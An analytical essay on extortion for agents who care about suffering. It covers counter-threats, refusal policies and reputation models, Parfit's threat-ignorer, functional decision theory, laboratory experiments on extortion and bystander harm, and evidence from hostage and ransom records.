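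Delegating the punishment to a machine makes Bob's threat credible, but the punishment is just as cruel. If Bob's concern is agent-neutral, he minds Alice's suffering no less when a machine causes it. But he can weigh that suffering before he installs the machine, when he may still be able to prevent the original harm.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threatener in the 120/80 example will harm the animals if the target has no machine. The target's expected loss is then 5 units. With a machine that always responds with the m = 40 penalty, the target loses 95 units instead of 50 if the threat is carried out. Installing the machine is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of harm roughly in half, to below about 5.3%. If the punishment had a moral cost of 1,000, the chance would have to fall below 0.5%. These figures exclude any savings on concessions, which would favour the machine,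 and the risk of punishing someone by mistake, which counts against it.

Police and courts are more familiar delegates. They can punish Alice even if Bob couldn't bring himself to, and people who dislike causing suffering already rely on them for protection against thieves. They don't help Bob if the law doesn't cover the harm that Alice threatens.

### When defence looks like aggression

*Factors of extortion scenarios* includes counter-threats among the preparations a potential target could make, but warns that others may be unable to tell them apart from preparations for extortion. Nash's formula shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose the threatener in the 120/80 example had made no threat. The target could then use his penalty, with h = 30, c = 5 and m = 0, to demand 12.5 units from her. She cannot be sure that he built it only for defence, so she may build a stronger threat of her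 own.

The essay also warns that willingness to use counter-threats could escalate a conflict, with especially bad outcomes for both sides. This risk is greater for someone who hates suffering. If the threatener harms the animals and the target responds with the m = 40 penalty, the target has lost the equivalent of 95 units. If the threatener then harms as many animals again, the target's loss reaches 145, compared with the 20 he could have paid at the start.

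Another policy in the essay is to punish people for making threats, even if they don't carry them out. This could deter threateners who expect their targets to give in. But it would sometimes cause suffering when nobody had suffered yet, so a suffering-focused target has reason to limit it to mild penalties, such as an agreement among potential targets to stop trading with extortionists. Such an agreement would also look less aggressive than a private weapon, because its members could not easily use it against someone who had threatened nobody.

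### Resource-linear targets

Someone who wants as many shrines to himself as possible has no special difficulty threatening back. He does not mind hurting Alice, so m is zero and he needs only a penalty that is worse for her than for him.

Linear values may even make a target's counter-threat more credible than diminishing returns would. Suppose Alice destroys 50 of the target's 100 units of resources, and punishing her would use up another 5. If his values are logarithmic, losing those 5 units is now as bad as losing 10 would have been when he had 100, so he has more reason not to punish her. If his values are linear, losing 5 units is only as bad as it was before.

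Whether a counterthreat works also depends on how the threatener values resources. If she values them linearly, destroying 30 of her 100 units removes 30% of their value to her. If their value to her levels off as w/(1 + w), where w is the number of units she has, the same loss removes only about 0.4%. Threatening to destroy wealth therefore works well against a linear threatener but poorly against one who is already close to her ceiling. To deter the latter without causing suffering, an agent has to threaten something else that she would hate to lose.

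## Models of refusing to pay

A target who cannot punish a threatener can still make her threat unprofitable by refusing to give in. If she is sure he will refuse, she gains nothing by threatening him, however much he cares about the harm, and she loses something if she carries out the threat. His exposure to extortion therefore depends on what she expects him to do as well as on what he values. A refusal policy is a standing commitment not to give in to threats of a given kind, and it works by changing what she expects.

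### Twenty demands

Suppose a threatener makes 20 demands in turn, each for 5 units. Each time, she threatens a loss that the target considers as bad as losing 50, and she is certain to act if he refuses. Each demand is worth meeting on its own, because he loses 5 by paying and the equivalent of 50 by refusing. But if he pays all 20 times, he loses 100.

If he refuses from the start and she gives up after carrying out the threat once, he loses only 50. If she carries it out twice, he loses 100, the same as if he had paid throughout, and if she carries it out three times, he loses 150. If she has the same chance of giving up each time she carries out the threat, refusing is better on average when that chance is above about one half.

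He also has to refuse early. He loses 45 more from an execution than from a payment and saves 5 for each later threat he avoids, so he needs nine rounds without threats to break even. Even if one execution is certain to end the threats, he gains by refusing only if he does so by the tenth round.

In round 20 there are no later threats to deter, so the target will pay. If both sides know this, nothing he does in round 19 can affect round 20, so he will pay in round 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the threatener can expect payment from the beginning.

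### Reputation and the chain store

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) describes this problem in business competition. A chain store faces a series of potential competitors, one in each town. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Fighting the first few entrants seems a sensible way to deter the rest, but reasoning backwards from the last town implies that the store will always share. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory. To apply the model to extortion, we can treat the store as the target, the competitors as threateners and fighting as refusing to pay.

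Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little doubt restores the sensible strategy of fighting. Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. If an ordinary store shares a market even once, it reveals that it doesn't, and every later competitor will enter. It therefore fights to preserve the doubt, and competitors who foresee this stay out.

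In Kreps and Wilson's model, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store enjoys fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain, if a competitor would gain as much from entering peacefully as it would lose in a price war. Such a competitor enters only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the store will share. If the store fights instead, competitors' estimate of the chance that it enjoys fighting at least doubles, and ten doublings turn one in a thousand into near certainty.

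That figure assumes that the target gains more from deterring one competitor than it loses in a fight. In the 20-demand example, the target must deter nine threats to make up for one that is carried out. Kreps and Wilson say that deterrence still works in such cases if enough rounds remain, though behaviour near the end is more complicated.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar results by supposing that competitors suspect the store of following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They also show that a store will build a reputation only if it is patient enough for a single fight that deterred every later competitor to repay its cost. Even in an endless series of demands, our target must therefore value a unit in the next round at more than 90% of a unit now.

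Later threateners must also be able to see what happened to earlier ones. A target who refuses in secret suffers the harm and gains no reputation, unless the same threatener returns. Even a known reputation for refusing deters only threateners who would give up if they expected a refusal. Milgrom and Roberts allow for competitors who would enter a market even if they were certain of a price war. Their counterpart in extortion is someone who enjoys cruelty, or who wanted to do the harm anyway and asks for money on the side.

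A threatener may also have a reputation to protect. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single competitor can enter repeatedly, and neither side is sure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting even if doing so is almost certain at the outset to hurt them in the short run, because the first to give in reveals weakness for the rest of the game. An extortionist who will make many more demands has the same reason to carry out a third threat after the first two have failed, and at that point refusing is worse for our target than paying.

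### When the harm falls on other people

Now suppose that the loss of 50 falls on strangers. A target who cares only about himself refuses every time and loses nothing. For a target with agent-neutral concern, the totals are the same as before, but different people bear the losses. When the harm was his own, he accepted a loss of 50 to save himself 100. Now strangers lose 50 when the threat is first carried out, while he saves 100, and they may gain nothing from the peace that follows. Accepting a loss for one's own later benefit is ordinary prudence, but leaving someone else to bear it needs a moral justification.

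He has a reason to refuse if his 100 units of money would otherwise relieve 100 units of suffering, because refusing then leads to 50 units of suffering and paying leads to 100. But if he cares only about suffering and could otherwise spend the money only on art, his only reason to refuse is the extra harm that later threateners might cause.

Whether a threat is to harm the target or to harm others also affects how easily he can get a reputation for refusing. In Kreps and Wilson's model, this reputation depends on the chance that he is the kind of person who would refuse anyway. Few people are indifferent to losing their own property, but many are indifferent to what happens to strangers or insects. If nobody knows the target's values, a threatener may think it quite likely that he doesn't care, and his refusal will seem to confirm it. A well-known animal campaigner cannot pass as indifferent,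 so he has to convince threateners that he refuses on principle. That is harder to believe of someone who has often said how terrible the harm would be.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out her threats, even at a loss. The others would know this and give in. She could even enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone. The best defence is to become a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats even when he will suffer for it, because a threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten him.

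Parfit tests the idea with two people on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that would kill them both, and she uses it to make the other work for her. Killing her wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless she regularly dials a secret number. Her slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, and she can plainly see that he has changed. One day she forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gives her a coconut. He refuses, and she blows them both up.

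Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, since this was very likely to free him at little risk. But he thinks refusing to give up the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the slave and better for no one. More generally, he thinks an act can be irrational even if it is rational to make yourself believe that the act is rational.

He also describes limits to what ignoring threats can achieve. It can only stop a person from becoming worse off than he was before anyone made threats. It doesn't work against what Parfit calls warnings, where the other side would lose nothing by doing the harm, so a powerful person can still exploit a weak one. Real people also cannot see each other's dispositions. Someone who would give in to a large threat has good reason to refuse a few small ones to look tough, so refusing small threats is weak evidence that he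 would refuse a large one. A reputation for refusing is limited in the same way, since a target who has accepted a loss of 50 has not shown that he would accept a loss of 5,000.

### Refusing after deterrence has failed

Whether the slave should have handed over the coconut depends partly on whether people should evaluate individual acts or general policies. Under causal decision theory, the most popular kind, people should compare the consequences of the acts now open to them, which favours handing it over. Under policy-based theories, they should instead follow the best general rule for responding to whatever they might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) applies this to a blackmailer with a computer virus. The best policy is to refuse, so the agent should refuse even after seeing that the blackmailer has released the virus.

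*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) defends a related view using Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the choice can't change what is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should treat the prediction and the choice as depending on the same decision procedure. On that view, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. A threatener who predicts her targets well plays the same role as the predictor, so a procedure that leads to refusal makes the threat less likely.

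The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this advice "insane" in some cases. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but this person already has been, and he can no longer choose not to be. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

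The two sides can agree on much of the arithmetic. Suppose a threatener demands 5 units only when she predicts that the target will pay, and always inflicts a loss of 50 if he refuses. If she predicts correctly 95% of the time, a target who always pays loses 4.75 units on average. A target who always refuses faces a threat only when she predicts wrongly, so he loses 2.5 on average. Always refusing is better if she is right more than about 91% of the time. If the threatened loss were 500, she would have to be right more than about 99% of the time for refusing to be better.

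There is still dispute about how the target should act once she has made a mistake and threatened him. This matters before any threat, because a target who will pay whenever deterrence fails does not really have a policy of refusing, and a good predictor will know it. Schwarz suggests that the target's values could give him a reason to refuse. If he is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is the best choice by his own values, even under causal decision theory. A target could likewise care about not rewarding extortion, but then preventing suffering would no longer be his only aim.

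The target could also refuse most of the time instead of always. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener 5 units, her demand for 5 is unprofitable as long as he pays less than half the time. If he pays just under half the time and she threatens him anyway, he loses about 27.5 units on average, instead of the 50 he would lose by always refusing. If carrying out the threat costs her only 1 unit, he must pay less than one time in six. The threatener has to know these odds, and the target has to stick to them even when the random choice is to refuse.

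### The race to commit first

A threatener can use the same methods. Parfit says that the bomber on the island was foolish not to threaten in advance to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If she had made that threat, the slave would have got himself killed by becoming a threat-ignorer.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threatener and a target who can predict each other perfectly. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener foresees this and leaves him alone. But if she is committed to carrying out her threat, he foresees that and pays. The essay finds no obvious solution and concludes that better prediction on both sides does not clearly favour either of them.

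Being the only side that predicts well can even be a disadvantage. A person whose commitments are visible to a much better predictor can commit first, knowing that the predictor will see the commitment and have to adapt to it. The predictor cannot use the same tactic if the other person cannot see its commitments.

A target can try to commit first by publicly promising never to pay, as the United States does with ransom demands from terrorists, so that giving in would damage his credibility. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests that he might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible, so that a threatener would gain nothing by providing it. Committing first works only if the threatener learns of it before she commits to her threat. If each side commits without knowing what the other has done, she carries out the threat and both are worse off than if either had waited.

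### Whether minimising suffering makes refusal harder

Someone whose only aim is to minimise suffering should adopt whichever policy leads to the least of it, even if some victims are left unprotected, because he has no rule against sacrificing a few people to spare many others. A parent who puts his own child first may find it much harder to refuse to pay, because sparing other families from future kidnappings does not make up for losing the child.

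As with a single threat, giving suffering extra weight favours paying only if the money would otherwise have gone to something other than reducing suffering. A target who gives suffering ten times the weight and would have spent the money on art loses 500 units of value if one threat is carried out, compared with 100 from meeting all 20 demands.

Agent-neutral concern can strengthen the case for refusing, because a target who has it also counts what happens to others who share his aim. Suppose ten such people each expect 20 demands for 5 units, and threateners will conclude from one person's refusal that all ten would refuse. By refusing and letting one threat be carried out, he can save the group 1,000 units. A self-regarding target would count only his own 100.

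The greater difficulty is probably psychological. The people or animals harmed by a refusal may be identifiable, while those it protects are unknown. A strict minimiser gives both groups the same weight in theory, but many people come to suffering-focused views through sympathy with particular victims, and that sympathy makes it hard to refuse when a threatener confronts them with such a victim. Threateners who know this will expect these people to give in, even if they have a stated policy of refusing.

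## Laboratory experiments on extortion and harm to third parties

### Demands backed by punishment

In *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011), most people paid at least something when they faced a demand backed by punishment, and hardly any refused every time. In each of 15 rounds, one player demanded money from another, who paid or refused, and the first player could punish a refusal. If both players cared only about money, then by the backward reasoning of the chain-store paradox the threatener would never punish, so the target would refuse every demand. Instead, threateners did punish, and they did so more often and more severely as they gained experience.

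In this game, from *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation* (Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah, 2012), the threatener could pay a quarter of her endowment to destroy any amount of the target's earnings up to 16 times what she had paid. Most demands would have left the two players with equal earnings. The figures imply that the target could start with about four times as much as she did. If he has 4 units and she has 1, an equalising demand is for 1.5 units and his critical risk is 1.5/4, or about 38%. A target who cared only about money should therefore pay only if he thought punishment was more likely than that.

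The prospect of punishment got targets to pay, but Bolle and colleagues found that targets either ignored actual punishment or reacted badly to it. Targets would pay tribute, but they resisted having everything taken from them bit by bit. This is mildly encouraging for someone who faces a long series of demands, because it suggests that the target would stop paying before he had nothing left.

Andrighetto and Grieco (2020), in *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests*, give fuller figures for a game with two targets. They put 171 students in Rome into groups of three for ten rounds, and each student earned between €2 and €19. The targets earned tokens by answering quiz questions. The threatener asked each target for a share, and each target decided how much of it to hand over. The threatener could then pay to remove up to three questions from a target's next round, which reduced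 what that target could earn.

On average, threateners asked for 32% to 48% of a target's earnings, depending on the version of the game. Targets handed over about a third of the amount requested, or 11% to 18% of their earnings. Andrighetto and Grieco say that threateners punished in fewer than 30% of cases, but the counts they list come to about 34%. In the last round, when no punishment was possible, targets still gave 17.5% of the amount requested, so some of the earlier payments were probably not concessions to a threat.

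Targets also responded to each other's choices. In one version, each target learned how much the other had given in the previous round. Those who learned that the other had given at least 30% of the request gave 47% on average, and the rest gave 23%. Punishment had no detectable effect in this version. If the same is true outside the laboratory, one person's refusal may protect others both by discouraging threateners and by making the others more willing to refuse.

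Nikiforakis and colleagues tested whether people resist more when they can see that a demand is unfair. A senior player suggested how much effort, from 0 to 10, a junior player should put into a joint project. Each unit of effort moved 2 units of earnings from the junior to the senior, and an effort of 3 gave each of them 18 units. Afterwards, the senior could punish the junior, spending 0.2 units for every unit of her earnings he destroyed. Over ten rounds, seniors repeatedly pushed for an effort above 3. They succeeded only slightly, and only when the juniors did not know the seniors' earnings.

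The possible payoffs were the same in both cases, so the yield rule can explain this difference only if juniors expected more punishment when they knew less. They may have, since seniors did punish more in that version. But the pattern also suggests that people dislike accepting terms they can see are unfair.

In all three experiments, targets who refused put their own earnings at risk. The experiments show that extortion can work without relying on the target's concern for others, but they don't show whether altruistic targets would give up more.

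### Extortionate strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

In a larger group of experiments, "extortion" has a different meaning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that when the game repeats, one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate player uses this to take most of the gains from cooperating, while the other player still scores highest by cooperating every time.

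Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, programmed a computer to play such a strategy. In their strongest version, the computer defects in the first round and always defects after the human defects. After the human cooperates, the computer cooperates with probability 0.692 if it also cooperated in that round, and 0.538 if it defected. With the payoffs above, this gives the following long-run averages.

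| How often the human cooperates | Human's points per round | Computer's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mutual defection would give each player one point a round, and the computer's gain above that is always three times the human's. A human who cares only about his own score should therefore cooperate every time. But cooperating only half the time lowers his score by 0.39 points a round and the computer's by 1.16, so he can punish the computer while losing a third as much as it does.

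Whether this is extortion in the sense used so far depends on the default. If both players would otherwise have defected, the human gains 0.91 points and the arrangement is a very unequal trade, but if both would have cooperated, he loses 1.09 points by going along with it. In either case, the computer only withholds cooperation, and nobody outside the game suffers.

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students in Germany play 60 rounds each against a computer, without telling them that their opponent was a computer. The computer used either an extortionate strategy or a generous one, which also rewards cooperation but never scores more than the other player. The students' average earnings, including a €10 fee for turning up, ranged from €17.65 against the most extortionate strategy to €26.78 against the most generous.

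The extortionate strategies earned more than their human opponents, but at €0.19 to €0.21 a round they earned less than the generous strategies, which earned about €0.24. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing generosity. When a student facing the strongest extortionate strategy cooperated 10% less often, the student lost about €0.011 a round and the computer lost €0.029.

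Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fair outcomes is an important part of the explanation, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. They doubt that the students had too little time to learn that cooperating earned them more money, because the generous strategies were just as complicated and gave similar financial incentives.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the opposite in a longer experiment, also with a computer as the opponent. Extortion earned more than generosity, and people eventually cooperated about as often with either strategy. The results suggest that some of the early resistance to extortion fades once people learn how much resisting lowers their own payoff. A threatener who can wait may therefore do better than the German experiment implies.

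In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace their partners. Those who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, whereas both earned 22.1 when the stronger player did not extort. However, players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a game in which extortion was profitable only after the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Partners often defected in response, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

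D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other without being told to. These attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down.

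These games test how people respond to an unfair share, which is only one part of a response to extortion. In these games, refusing hurts the extortioner and the person who refuses. In Bob's case, refusing may hurt animals that have done nothing to him, so anger at Alice would push him to refuse, while concern for her victims would push him to give in.

### When refusing also hurts a bystander

A three-person version of the ultimatum game comes closer to Bob's case. In the ordinary version, a proposer suggests how to divide some money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Güth and van Damme (1998) added a third player who has no say and also gets nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A greedy proposer can therefore hope that the responder will accept a poor offer to spare the third player.

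The working-paper version, *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, reports an experiment with 216 Tilburg University undergraduates, mostly economics students, who played for cash. Depending on the round or the group, the responder saw the whole proposal, only his own share, or only the third player's share. Responders rejected 39 of 540 proposals (about 7%). When they could see their own share, they were offered about a third of the money on average. The third player usually got much less.

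Responders showed little concern for the third player. Once they had some experience, they never rejected a proposal purely because it treated that player badly. They may still have accepted bad offers for the third player's sake, since someone who cared about that player might reject an unfair division in protest or accept it to save what little the player would get.

In groups that rotated through all three conditions, responders rejected 18 of 108 proposals when they saw only the third player's share, compared with 1 when they saw everything and 3 when they saw only their own share. If responders had strongly wanted to spare the third player, they should have rejected less often when they could see only that player's loss. But they probably expected to receive very little themselves, so they thought they had little to lose by rejecting. They also seem to have treated the third player's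 share as a sign of the proposer's greed, and they rejected high shares as well as low ones. In groups that stayed in one condition throughout, responders did not reject more often when they saw only the third player's share.

The experiment therefore gives no sign that responders accept worse offers to protect a bystander, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. In later rounds where everything was visible, the responder's share averaged about 40 units and the third player's about 10. A responder who valued the third player's money exactly as much as his own would have counted rejection as a loss of 50 units instead of 40, only a quarter more. Concern for the animals could affect Bob's decision much more if they stand to lose far more than he does.

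The bystander's loss also differs from the harm Alice threatens. The bystander misses out on a windfall but ends up no worse off than before the experiment. If the responder rejects the offer, the loss is certain and results from his own decision, without a further choice by the proposer. Someone who gives less weight to harm done by others could resist Alice on those grounds, but would have less reason to discount the bystander's loss.

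Bystanders also appear to matter little in later work. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* reports that adding a passive bystander does not fundamentally change the bargaining between proposer and responder, and that these bystanders mostly receive small amounts.

### The missing experiment

The central empirical claim, that caring more about others makes a person easier to extort, appears not to have been tested directly in the laboratory. There appears to be no published experiment in which refusing an extortionate demand would harm a charity or a stranger. Nor does any experiment appear to have measured participants' altruism first and then how much they concede to a threat against someone else.

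Some experiments come close to testing extortion through threats to third parties. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, relate bargaining to how much weight people give to others' payoffs compared with their own. But an ordinary ultimatum game involves no threat to an outsider. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elect representatives who contribute towards a shared target. Selfish representatives can contribute less and rely on the others to make up the difference. Caring about the target makes a group exploitable in this game, but each group also has its own interests at stake.

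A direct test would not be difficult. Experimenters could tell participants that a charity has a 50% chance of losing a €10 donation in a random draw, and ask how much they would pay to prevent it. They could then replace the draw with another participant who demands money and, if refused, has the same chance of cancelling the donation. Participants who cared only about the donation would pay the same in both cases. If the resentment of unfair treatment seen in the prisoner's dilemma carries over, many would pay less to the other participant than to avoid the draw. Comparing people who offered different amounts in the first stage would show whether those who care more about the donation concede more, or whether the most altruistic people are also the most determined to refuse.

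### Small stakes, strangers and students

Even that experiment would provide little evidence about intense concern. Resisting extortion would have cost the students in Germany very little. Against the strongest strategy, cooperating 10% less often for all 60 rounds would have cost about 66 cents. Some people who would give up 66 cents to punish an unfair opponent would presumably not let a child die for the same reason. Experiments with small stakes can show that people care about more than their own payoff, but not how they would weigh fairness against a severe harm.

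Because players in the laboratory are anonymous, a threatener, unlike Alice, usually knows nothing about her target's moral views. The experiments therefore can't show how often threateners would single out people known to hate suffering. Anonymous players also have little reason to fear revenge after the session or to protect a reputation outside it, which may make them more willing to threaten and less willing to refuse.

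Student samples probably contain few people who would give up most of what they own to prevent suffering among strangers or animals. An average over economics and biology students could hide a small group who would concede almost everything. Researchers could recruit such people, for example through animal charities, and compare them with others of similar income.

Researchers cannot ethically threaten real suffering on the scale that matters for the long-term future. They could vary a charity's possible loss from one vaccine dose to a hundred and see whether concessions keep rising, but a person's concessions may rise over that range and still stop rising at much larger losses. Hypothetical questions about trillions of victims would show what people think they would do, but participants would lose nothing by saying they would pay or refuse.

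## Hostage and ransom records

Kidnappers can threaten to kill someone the target cares about, which experimenters cannot do. The United States and Britain publicly refuse to pay terrorists, several other European governments reportedly do pay, and families and companies pay criminals in many countries. Because these responses differ, the records give some evidence on whether willingness to pay attracts more kidnappings and whether refusing leads to more hostages being killed, both of which could be true.

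Brian Jenkins began studying hostage-taking at RAND in 1972 and later worked on ransom cases as a private consultant. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) describes how the policy arose. In 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador, and the Brazilian government released 15 prisoners to free him. Over the next 15 months, guerrillas also seized the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors. The number of prisoners exchanged rose to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss.

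At that stage the United States wanted host governments to do whatever would free its diplomats. Its position hardened in March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the captors killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Official US policy ever since has been to refuse such demands.

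### Whether paying attracts kidnappers

In 2012 a senior US Treasury official claimed that kidnappers preferred not to take American or British hostages because they knew they would get no ransom. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler tested this in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They used data on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 to compare three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Canada. The last two groups overlap.

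Their Bayesian Poisson change-point model treats kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate. The rate can jump at dates inferred from the data, and the model estimates how much it rises when kidnappers win concessions. According to Jenkins, they found that concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. They also estimated that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise after 2001 by refusing concessions. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that concessions increased later kidnappings the most.

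The policies behind these estimates differ less than the official statements suggest. The table shows how often kidnappers got a concession in Brandt, George and Sandler's data.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other EU countries | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Kidnappers who held Americans after 2001 still got something in about one case in ten, often because someone other than the US government paid.

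By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. New America, a policy institute in Washington, used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The largest national groups were Americans (225), Italians (148), French (143) and British (137).

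These results conflict less than they seem to. New America compares totals across countries, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more kidnappings there would have been if a country had conceded more. Americans may be frequent targets because of US foreign policy, and would be targeted even more often if the US paid ransoms. Sandler says roughly this in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a summary from his university.

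Totals also depend on how many people from each country kidnappers could reach. If three times as many Americans as French people lived or travelled in dangerous places, 225 American hostages and 143 French ones would mean that each American was about half as likely to be taken as each French person.

Kidnappers may also choose victims without regard to nationality. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, whose 2015 report Jenkins reviews, concluded that jihadist groups mostly took whoever was within reach, and that nationality affected what happened to the hostages afterwards. If so, a comparison between countries could miss the effect of paying. Suppose a French ransom encourages a gang to hunt for more Westerners, and the next one it finds is American. The French ransom has then led to a kidnapping that is counted in the American total. Loertscher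 and Milton acknowledge that ransoms may encourage groups to expand their operations generally.

Any record of concessions will also miss some ransom payments. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 *New York Times* investigation that found European governments had secretly helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates take in at least $125 million from kidnappings, while mostly denying that they paid. The number of victims is uncertain too. Sandler's university counts 84 Americans kidnapped since 2001, while New America counts 225. The Global Terrorism Database, which Jenkins uses, has 94 for 2000–2016. Because there are so few cases a year and the sources differ on which captors to include, a handful of incidents can change a trend.

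Jenkins admits to being "on soft ground", but thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing deters it. Examples of the former include the kidnappers' rising demands in Brazil and the hostage-taking in Lebanon in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for its help in freeing American hostages. Some hostages came home, but the captors seized more people to trade. In Uruguay, the government refused to bargain but kidnappings continued, often because the guerrillas wanted publicity and made no demands.

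By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in Brazil, where the government had conceded to kidnappers' demands; in Uruguay, where it had refused; and in Argentina, where it refused but companies paid. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to brutal campaigns that destroyed the groups responsible, though he does not endorse the brutality. He considers capturing kidnappers more important than any policy on concessions.

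### What refusing costs the hostages

The evidence that refusing to pay ransoms endangers existing hostages is stronger. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In the whole database, captors murdered 41 of the 225 American hostages (18%), 14 of the 137 British (10%) and 35 of the 823 others (4%).

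Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference. Comparing hostages held by the same captor reduces this problem. The Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity. Loertscher and Milton also point out that jihadists regarded France much as they regarded the United States, yet released far more French hostages.

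In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after the failed rescue that began this change, counting the hostage whom the raid was meant to save. These deaths do not show the effect of refusing ransoms alone, because rescue attempts are also dangerous. One in five attempts to free hostages from jihadists killed the hostage.

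Refusing to pay ransoms could still save lives overall if it prevented enough kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues estimate that paying would have led to 187 kidnappings of American or British citizens for every 100 that took place. On that estimate, refusing reduces murders only if it makes each hostage less than 1.87 times as likely to be murdered. In New America's figures, American hostages were about 4.3 times as likely to be murdered as Western hostages who were neither American nor British, and British hostages were about 2.4 times as likely. Refusing therefore leads to more murders of Americans if it causes more than about a quarter of their extra risk, and more murders of Britons if it causes more than about three-fifths of theirs.

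This calculation counts only murdered hostages. It leaves out the people whom terrorists kill using ransom money, any kidnappings of other countries' citizens that the payment encourages, and the time that the 87 additional hostages spend in captivity. Someone who cares mainly about suffering would give the time in captivity a lot of weight. All three factors favour refusing to pay, but nobody seems to have estimated them well enough to settle whether refusing is better.

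The murder rates also depend on what other countries do. Captors who hold hostages of several nationalities can kill one whose government refuses to pay in order to frighten governments that might. A threatener normally loses something by carrying out a threat, but here the killing raises the ransom the captors can get for the remaining hostages. A country that refuses while its allies pay may therefore put its citizens in more danger than if its allies refused too.

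### Organised bargaining

A target can also pay but keep the payment small. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, has studied how insurers do this in criminal kidnappings. In her account, Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), the main danger is a large, quick payment, because news of it spreads among criminals and kidnapping booms. For example, a few very high ransoms in Somalia caused a surge in piracy that only a costly military intervention could stop.

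Ransoms rose sharply in Argentina when guerrillas kidnapped executives whose companies cared more about getting them back than about the money. According to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*, ransoms there peaked at $60 million for the businessman Jorge Born, the highest known in modern times.

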